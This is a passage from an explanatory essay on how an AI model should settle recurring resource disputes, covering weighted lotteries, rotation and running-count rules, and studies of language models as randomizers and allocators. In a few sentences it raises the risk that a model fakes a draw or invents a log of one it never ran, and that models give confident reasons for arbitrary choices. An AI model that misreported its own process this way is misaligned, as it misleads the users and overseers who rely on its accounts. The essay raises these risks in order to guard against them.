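Piller reads Broome as saying that giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally, whatever a chance is worth to the person who loses, so chances don't need to be valuable in themselves. Vredenburgh also leans toward this reading. She points out that if a lottery were fair merely because it gave people something they want, giving everyone a lollipop would make an unfair draw fairer.

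The objection is much weaker for the room, because repeated draws do produce shares. Over ten weeks at 60 to 40, Ben can expect to get the room for four afternoons. The handbook is a harder case, because the team chooses its spelling once and the losing side gets nothing beyond its chance of winning. A draw is still reasonable before anyone has written a chapter, because neither side has much of a claim and they mainly need an answer.

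Taxi money can be divided, so there is little reason to draw lots for it. If the budget can't cover two valid claims, the assistant can pay part of each.

### Do lots waste the good on weaker claims?

The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines one person who needs a medicine to save her life and another who needs it to save his little finger. If a life is about a thousand times as important as a finger, a weighted lottery gives the second person roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the medicine. Hooker asks how it could be right to take any risk of that happening, and thinks it completely fair to give the medicine to the person with the stronger claim.

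Piller changes the example so that the benefit is the same for both people. Two colleagues finish a job early, and one of them may go home. If one did nine-tenths of the work, Piller thinks it would be seriously unfair if the other won a draw and went home. If they contributed 51% and 49%, he finds a draw reasonable. He argues that Broome's theory allows both answers, because a weighted lottery is fair as a procedure but can produce an unfair outcome. The greater the difference between the claims, the more unfair that outcome would be.

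A little algebra helps to locate the change. Let $p$ be the stronger claimant's share of the total, so that $p = 0.6$ for Ana. Always choosing her takes away Ben's chance of $1-p$. A draw instead carries a risk of $1-p$ that the weaker claim wins, and the gap between the claims is $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$. If an unfair outcome counts $k$ times as much as a lost chance of the same size, the draw is fairer when

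$$k\,(1-p)(2p-1) < 1-p, \quad \text{or} \quad 2p-1 < \frac{1}{k}$$

Piller's answers imply that $k$ is more than 1.25 (from 90 to 10) and less than 50 (from 51 to 49). At 60 to 40, the draw is fairer only if $k$ is less than 5, so his answers don't settle Ana and Ben's case. The team has to decide how bad it would be for the weaker claim to win. For a meeting room it usually wouldn't be very bad, which favors a draw. But if Ben needs the room because he uses a wheelchair and can't get into any other, he should get it without a draw.

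*Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* (Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka, 2024) describes weighted lotteries as a way to balance comparative fairness against absolute fairness in rescue cases. Broome's theory covers only comparative fairness.

The handbook should have one draw at most, because drawing again for each chapter would almost certainly leave it with two spellings.

### Judges who toss coins

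In 1811, an American judge wrote that deciding a contested case by lot "must be reprobated by every honest man". In 1964, the English judge Lord Justice Diplock said that a judge "must not spin a coin or consult an astrologer", according to LCCSA's *Weird cases* (2014), a note on a London lawyers' association website. Courts punish judges for using lots, which is puzzling if lots are fair.

Samaha (2009) raises another puzzle in *Randomization in Adjudication*: most courts assign cases to judges by lot. Because judges differ in ability and ideology, this also randomizes some results. If seven of a court's ten judges would rule for a tenant, random assignment gives her a 70% chance of winning, even though none of the ten would be willing to decide her case by tossing a coin.

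Samaha defends both the ban on deciding cases by lot and the random assignment of judges. He tentatively concludes that a complete ban may be the best rule for fallible judges who need public trust. Good judges, however, are scarce and can't be shared between courtrooms, so random assignment gives litigants a fair chance of getting one. It also reflects the mix of judges that the appointments process produced, and it lets researchers study how much the choice of judge matters.

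Judges also seem to have little objection when other officials decide by lot. Samaha found almost no case in which a court struck down an official decision because it was deliberately random. Apparently nobody challenged the 1969 Vietnam draft lottery in court for relying on chance, but someone did challenge it for not being random enough, and a federal judge took that complaint seriously.

The taxi dispute is like a court case. Ana either is or isn't entitled to the money under the policy, whatever Ben's situation. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials from their proposal for the same reason, since a court must judge each defendant separately. A lottery with odds matched to the assistant's doubts wouldn't help. If the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that eight o'clock is late, it will be wrong 20% of the time if it always refuses to pay, but 32% of the time if it pays at random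 in 20% of cases.

Deciding who gets the room is more like the draft or the assignment of judges, because several people have claims to something that only some of them can get. The ban on judges deciding cases by coin toss is therefore a good reason not to draw lots in the taxi dispute, but it is not a good reason to avoid drawing lots for the room.

### Is an inconsistent model already a lottery?

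Du found that models sometimes choose differently when they get the same prompt twice. This variation can look like a built-in lottery.

In a fair lottery, each person's odds have to match the strength of their claim. When a model's varying answers serve as the lottery, nobody knows the odds, and they depend on the order of the requests. A model might choose Ana 80% of the time when her request comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. Ben's chance would then be 20% if the software lists people alphabetically and 60% if it lists him first, even though his claim is the same.

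Samaha distinguishes statistical randomness, in which every outcome is equally likely, from epistemic randomness, which depends on what people know. An inconsistent model may be epistemically random as long as nobody can predict what it will do. It is no longer random in that sense once a user notices that the first request usually wins and starts sending hers early.

Spiekermann argues in *Good Reasons for Losers* that equal chances beforehand don't justify a loss unless the result could also easily have gone the other way. If an assistant nearly always grants the first request and the software always lists Ben second, the assistant can't truthfully tell him that his request could easily have been granted.

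Jain and colleagues deny that the inconsistency of human judges can replace a lottery, because it doesn't spread losses according to people's claims, and prejudice often concentrates the losses on the same groups. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, also finds reason to prefer an artificial lottery to a "natural" one that people suspect of bias.

A developer could randomly shuffle the order of the requests before each decision. The imaginary model would then choose Ana 60% of the time on average, and a model that always grants the first request would choose each user half the time. The shuffle would remove the advantage of being listed in a particular position, but not a bias toward senior job titles. Since the shuffle already needs an outside source of randomness, the developer might as well use that source to draw the winner at odds the team has chosen.

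### Asking a model to choose at random

Telling the model to pick at random doesn't work well either. For *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 tasks with interchangeable options, half in text and half with images. They told seven models to choose at random and ran each task 50 times, with reasoning switched off. In some four-option tasks, a model chose the same option up to 97% of the time, instead of the 25% expected by chance.

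They scored each model with an index based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the choices are spread:

$$RI = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{K} P_i \ln P_i}{\ln K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $P_i$ is the share of runs in which the model chose option $i$. The index is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if the model always makes the same choice. The table gives the averages for four of the models on the text tasks.

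| Model | Index in English | Index in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.784 | 0.179 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.778 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.597 | 0.469 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.111 | 0.094 |

For a single choice between two people, an index of 0.784 would mean that one of them won about 77% of the time, and 0.111 would mean about 98.5%. Kimi's results show that the odds can also change with the language of the request, which would be a poor reason for Ben to lose the room. Zheng and colleagues report that the models often gave fluent justifications for choices that had no logical basis.

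Models fail at weighted draws in a more predictable way. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the stated probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 separate runs. Raising the temperature setting to its maximum made almost no difference. All eight models tested nearly always gave the answer assigned the higher probability, even when the split was 49% to 51%. A model asked to run the 60 to 40 draw would therefore probably give Ana the room every week, which is the rule the lottery was meant to replace.

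At exactly even odds, the models' choices depended heavily on the wording and order of the options. Gemini chose one wording 75.5% of the time when it came first and 62.6% when it came second. Asking for ten answers at once brought the average closer to the stated odds, but the results were too regular, so someone who knew the early ones could often guess the later ones. At 15%, most of the models usually produced exactly one "1" in ten answers, which would happen only about 35% of the time in a real draw.

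The models seem able to calculate the right odds, even when they don't follow them. In a genetics problem where the best strategy was to choose option A 40% of the time, they calculated the 40% correctly but almost never chose A. When Yang and Zhang explicitly asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to use code, the models wrote a correct program that produced the right odds.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) proposes a technique called verbalized rejection sampling to reduce the bias in models' coin flips, and newer models may also choose more evenly. But a team doesn't need either, since any computer can generate a random number.

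### Running a proper draw

For Thursday's room, the draw could work like this:

1. The assistant stops taking requests at noon on Wednesday and lists everyone with a claim.
2. It announces the odds and the reasons for them, and assigns the numbers 1 to 60 to Ana and 61 to 100 to Ben.
3. A program outside the model generates one whole number from 1 to 100.
4. The program writes the odds, the number, the time and the winner to a log that Ana and Ben can both read.
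5. The assistant books the room for the winner and refuses to draw again.

The assistant must set the odds before the draw because they are the easiest part to manipulate. If it already knows that the number drawn is 57 when it assigns each user a range, it can pick the winner and still claim to have held a lottery. The log should come from the program that draws the number, since a model can produce a convincing account of a draw it never ran. If colleagues don't trust the program, they can agree to use a number that an outside body will publish after the requests close.

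Setting the odds is the hardest part. The philosophers James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that claims are almost impossible to measure accurately, and that a lottery with the wrong weights is unfair. Piller replies that claims may only have a rough strength, in which case any weight within a range would do, and a team could pick one at random before the draw. This has the same effect as using the average, so if the team picks evenly between 50% and 70% for Ana, her overall chance is 60%. The team could use even odds when the claims are close, use 60 to 40 when one is clearly but modestly stronger, and skip the draw when the gap is large.

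The ban on second draws matters for the same reason that people shouldn't be able to repeat a request until the model agrees. If Ben could ask for up to three draws and stop when he won, his chance would rise from 40% to about 78%. The assistant could also rerun the program until the result favored one person, so the program should accept only one draw for each dispute. A fault, such as entering the wrong odds, is a good reason to cancel a result, but the team should define faults in advance and apply the rule regardless of who won. If Ana wins and then cancels her meeting, the room goes to Ben without another draw.

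## Should the person who lost last time win this time?

Ben can lose a fair draw week after week. Earlier results don't affect later draws, so after he loses four coin tosses, his chance of winning the fifth is still one half. He may feel that four losses entitle him to better odds.

Only someone who comes back can make that complaint. If Carla and Dev want the room next, neither has lost to the other before, and Ben's losses are no reason to favor either. But when Ana and Ben clash again, Ben can point to the afternoons he went without the room. In Broome's terms, he has a claim to some share of the room over the months, and the draws have not met it. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, describe colleagues who regularly have to agree on a meeting time, and call it unacceptable if the same colleague always has to compromise. They add that people who lose every vote may eventually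 stop voting.

### Equal chances and equal results

Suppose Ana and Ben have equal claims to the room and toss a coin for it ten weeks running. The chance that one of them gets it eight times or more is

$$2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{0} + \binom{10}{1} + \binom{10}{2}}{2^{10}} = \frac{112}{1024} \approx 11\%$$

An even split of five each happens only about 25% of the time. Strict turns produce it every time.

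More tosses bring the two people's shares closer together, but the gap in afternoons typically grows. After $n$ tosses it is about $\sqrt{n}$, so with one toss a week it is about three afternoons after ten weeks and ten after a hundred.

Someone who cares only about chances will see nothing wrong with an 8 to 2 split, since Ana and Ben had the same odds every week. That view is easiest to accept when something can be given only once, because an equal chance is then the most that two people with equal claims can both get. The room is available every Thursday, so the team can equalize the results too, and still toss a coin to decide who goes first.

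### Where strict turns fail

Taking turns equalizes the number of afternoons, which may be worth very different amounts. Suppose the next four Thursdays are worth this much to each of them:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

If Ana goes first, she gets $10 + 10 = 20$ and Ben gets $8 + 8 = 16$, for a total of 36. If Ben goes first, he gets $2 + 2 = 4$ and Ana gets $1 + 1 = 2$, for a total of 6. Both schedules give each person two afternoons. A weekly coin toss would produce a total of 21 on average, so taking turns does much worse than chance if the wrong person goes first.

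When Ben goes first, each of them would prefer the other's weeks to their own. An assistant that let people trade turns would fix this schedule. Trading would help less when needs come up at short notice, and strict turns can also give the room to someone who has no use for it that week.

### A running count

Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos (2023), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness*, study a more flexible rule for sharing things like microscopes, computing clusters and "the nice big conference room". For two people with equal shares, it works like this:

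1. Each week, the assistant asks who wants the room.
2. If only one person asks, that person gets it.
3. If both ask, the room goes to whoever has had it fewer times.
4. If they have had it equally often, the assistant can break the tie in any way, such as by a coin toss.
5. Every afternoon in the room adds one to that person's count, even if nobody else wanted it.

The team can also give people unequal shares. If $A_i$ is the number of times person $i$ has had the room and $\alpha_i$ is their share, the room goes to whoever has the lowest

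$$\frac{A_i + 1}{\alpha_i}$$

among those who ask. With shares of 60% for Ana and 40% for Ben, and both asking every week, Ana gets exactly six of the first ten afternoons and Ben gets four. A lottery weighted 60 to 40 produces the same split only on average.

The rule comes with a guarantee. Call the value of Ana's favorite half of the weeks her ideal. If she asks only in those weeks, and her needs vary independently from week to week, then over time she gets at least

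$$\frac{1}{2 - \alpha} = \frac{1}{2 - 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

of her ideal, apart from a small fixed loss, whatever Ben does.

With only two people, Ben can beat Ana only when he has had the room no more often than she has, and each time he does, his count goes up. The number of weeks in which she would lose if she asked therefore can't exceed her wins by more than one. Let $b$ be the share of such weeks. She asks in half the weeks, at times Ben can't foresee, so she wins in $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)$ of all weeks. In the long run, $b \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)$, so $b$ is at most one third and she wins at least two thirds of her requests.

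In the four-week example, Ana's best weeks are the first and third, and Ben's are the second and fourth. If they ask only for those weeks, they never clash, and the total is 36 no matter who would have won a toss.

Now suppose Ben asks every week, wins the toss in week 1 and has week 2 to himself. Ana wins in week 3 because he has had the room twice and she hasn't had it at all. By week 5 the count is three to one, and she will win every later request if they continue this way. Ben's asking every week gained him one afternoon worth 2 and lost Ana one worth 10, but he can't do this again. If both of them ask every week, the rule does little better than taking turns, and an unlucky series of tosses could still bring the total down to 6.

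The guarantee is weaker when needs are predictable. If Ben knows that Ana's client always visits on the first Thursday of the month, he can hold back in other weeks and compete for that one. Fikioris and colleagues measure predictability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means each week is independent of the last. At 0.5, their general guarantee for two equal users falls from 67% of the ideal to 30%.

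### Which wins should count?

Suppose Ben goes on leave for ten weeks and Ana uses the empty room. When he returns, the count is ten to nothing, so he can beat her in the next ten clashes, even though her afternoons there did him no harm. Lackner and Maly prove more generally that a rule based only on how often people have won, or only on how often they have lost, can't limit the length of losing streaks.

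They also discuss the principle that unanimous decisions shouldn't affect later ones, which would help here. Applied to the room, it would mean counting only the afternoons that both people wanted. But then Ben could ask every week without the afternoons he had to himself counting against him, and he would win half of the afternoons Ana asked for indefinitely, instead of gaining a single one. The team has to choose between penalizing people for using a room nobody else wanted and letting them ask for a room they don't need without penalty. It would be odd to penalize someone for using the room while a colleague was on leave, so a sensible compromise is to pause the count during absences.

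Perpetual Reset, a rule from the same literature, bases each person's weight on their recent losses instead. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. Losing adds 1 to a person's weight, winning sets it back to 1, and the option whose supporters have the largest combined weight wins. In a group of $n$ people, nobody can lose $2n-2$ times in a row. With two people, nobody can lose twice in a row, so whoever lost the last clash wins the next.

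Giving priority to whoever lost last time answers Ben's complaint directly, but it ignores how much each clash matters. It also rewards losing on purpose. If it's Ana's turn to win, Ben can ask for a Thursday he doesn't need, lose it, and then have priority for one he does need.

In larger groups, always siding with the person who has lost the most can work badly. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) considers 100 people who make 100 choices between two options, where no two people disagree more than once. Under this rule, somebody can still lose 50 times. A gentler rule raises each person's weight by a small fixed percentage after a loss, then picks the option that adds least to the total weight. When conflicts are rare, this keeps everyone's losses growing more slowly than the number of decisions. It can't help two people who always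 disagree, since one of them must lose at least half the time.

### People who exaggerate

If the assistant gives the room to whoever reports the greater need, both users have a reason to report a 10 every week. The running count avoids this by asking only for a yes or no, but users can still be strategic about when they ask. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (Lin, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the rule has no stable outcome, even with two people, if each asks whenever their need is above some fixed level. Whatever levels they choose, one of them would gain by changing.

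Their own remedy is to make people pay for asking. Over ten weeks, Ana and Ben would each get five tokens. A request costs one token, whether or not it succeeds, and if both ask, a coin toss decides. Wasting a token on an unimportant week leaves Ana without one for a week that matters, so she does best by asking in her five favorite weeks. If Ben does the same, she faces no competition half the time and wins half of the remaining clashes:

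$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

She can therefore expect three quarters of her ideal. Ben can't push her below that by bidding strategically, because he also has only five tokens. No rule can promise both of them more, because if each needs the room in a random half of the weeks, both will need it in a quarter of the weeks, and one of them will have to go without.

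The drawback is that in about a quarter of the weeks neither of them asks, so the room stays empty even if one of them had a minor use for it. Under the running count, somebody gets the room whenever anybody asks. Ten weeks is also short for a rule whose guarantee holds on average. The full version includes a few spare tokens so that people rarely run out.

The best guarantees are lower when there are many users. *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule that reaches 62.5% of the ideal, close to the limit of about 63% for any rule in a large group. The rule gives the room at random to one of the people who ask for it, and only the winner pays. The price rises with competition, from about 1.3 credits when one person asks to 2 credits when three do.

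### Losses of different sizes

Counting losses treats them all alike, although losing the room before a client presentation is worse than losing it before a routine catch-up. The assistant could instead keep a running total of the benefit each person has received. *Credit Fairness* (2026) describes a rule of this kind, whose goal in each round is to make the lowest running total as high as possible.

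In the four-week example, Ana gets the room in week 1 and Ben gets it in week 2, which puts her ahead by 10 to 8. Ben then gets week 3 because he is behind, although it is worth only 2 to him and 10 to Ana. They are now tied at 10, and Ben gets week 4 as well because it is worth more to him. Ana ends with 10 and Ben with 18. If the assistant had given week 3 to Ana, they would have finished with 20 and 16, so the rule left the worse-off person with less than she could have had. It failed because it corrected a small imbalance immediately, without information about later weeks.

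*Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2024) sets a looser standard. After every round, nobody should prefer another person's pile to their own once a single item is removed from the other person's pile. The schedule of turns that starts with Ben fails this test badly, because even without one of Ana's two afternoons, her pile is worth 8 to him, twice as much as his own. But *Temporal Fair Division* (2024) reports a proof that no method can always meet this standard and also avoid waste after every round, even with two people. An allocation is wasteful if another one would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

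Totals based on reported benefit also bring back the problem of honesty. Ben can keep his total low, and so keep his priority, by saying that the afternoons he had weren't much use to him. For a meeting room, the simple count is probably better. The team can handle rare serious needs separately, like that of the wheelchair user who can't get into any other room.

### Newcomers and records

Suppose Carla joins when Ana and Ben have each had the room ten times. Her count is zero, so she could win the room ten times over either of them before the counts are equal. The team could start her at the same count as the others. It could also reset everyone's count to zero. Fikioris and colleagues show that this is fairly harmless under their rule, because a person loses only a fixed amount from each restart, however long the history was. A restart cancels whatever the team owed Ben, so it's better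 to do it when the counts are close.

Another method compares each person's wins with their quota, the number they should have had by now. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) describes one such voting rule, Perpetual Quota, which gives priority to people who are below their quota. If Carla's quota starts growing the day she joins, she has no earlier shortfall to make up.

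All of these methods need a running count that identifies Ana and Ben by name, whereas a record of precedents can refer to someone as "the user with the deadline". An assistant with separate memories for each user could lose track of the count, and if it kept shared notes that users can edit, Ben could add a loss he never suffered. A program should keep the count and update it whenever someone uses the room, with a log that everyone can read.

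The team also has to decide which disputes to count together. If Ana wins the room and Ben wins the projector, they are even in a combined count, though the projector may matter far less. Keeping separate counts avoids that comparison, but the team may then overlook someone who narrowly loses in every count.

### Spelling and taxi fares

If Ana and Ben took turns choosing the handbook's spelling, it would alternate between British and American chapters, which neither of them wants. The team could still take turns across standards. If Ana got her way on spelling, Ben could choose the date format, and each choice would apply to the whole book.

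Taking turns makes no sense for the taxi policy. After paying Ana's claim over Ben's objection, the assistant would have to refuse the next valid claim because it was the objector's turn to win. Even if the assistant wrongly refused to pay for one of Ben's rides last month, it should pay for that ride now rather than let him win a later dispute that he ought to lose.

### How language models divide things

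People who play the same game repeatedly often start taking turns without being told to. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes a game in which two players get nothing if they choose the same option, and otherwise one gets 3 and the other gets 2. Alternating who gets the 3 is efficient and fair. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-4 on a similar game in which people tend to alternate. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, even when its partner took turns. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of such a game, while Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed to. These models were players with something to gain, so the results are weak evidence of how they would act as a neutral assistant.

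In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models as repeated allocators. Each model handed out tasks to 12 recipients over about 100 turns. The recipients were smaller language models of differing ability, and receiving a task counted as a benefit. Giving tasks to the most able recipients produced more correct answers for the cost but was less equal than spreading them out. The score multiplied efficiency by evenness, with an evenness of 1 meaning that every recipient got the same number of tasks.

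| Allocator | Evenness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 36.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.637 | 28.48 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.415 | 17.97 |

The "fewest so far" rule, which is similar to the running count, beat every model. That comparison somewhat favors the rule, because it used the full count while the models were given only the last three turns of history. All 20 models also spread the tasks less evenly than random choice did, and 15 had a lower overall score than random choice. Asking for shorter answers made the models less even-handed. DeepSeek-V3's evenness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when it was limited to a one-sentence explanation. Promising rewards for equality, or threatening penalties for inequality, raised evenness by 0.08 on average across ten models.

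Shi and colleagues had no human allocators for comparison. Studies that compare models with people use one-time divisions. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models ten problems from an earlier experiment with people and ran each problem 100 times. One of their illustrations has three goods, worth 45, 20 and 35 to one person and 35, 40 and 25 to another. Giving the third good to the first person and the first good to the second leaves both with 35 but discards the second good. Giving the second good to the second person and the other two to the first produces the largest total, split 80 to 40.

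People often chose the division with the smallest gap between recipients. The four models tested, all now old, rarely did so unless it had some other advantage. But when given a menu of divisions, two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consistently picked the most equal one. So part of the difference seems to come from the models' difficulty in finding an equal division, not only from what they count as fair.

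Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, put newer models in the role of a recipient. They reused questions that 150 people had answered about their own share of a pirate treasure, such as whether it was acceptable or whether they would swap it for someone else's. Models gave the same answer as the matching person 55% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest, matched 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. The models applied stricter standards of fairness than people did and, unlike some people, almost never accepted a swap that helped someone else but left them worse off.

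We can't tell from these comparisons whether a model would favor Ben because he lost last week, or whether people would want it to. A team could test its own assistant by giving it the same clash with histories in which Ben has lost zero, one or four times, and counting how often he wins. It should also check what the assistant does when the history is missing. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found that models often fill gaps in people's stated preferences with assumptions they don't mention. A model that does the same with a missing count of losses might assume, without evidence, that it is someone's turn to win.
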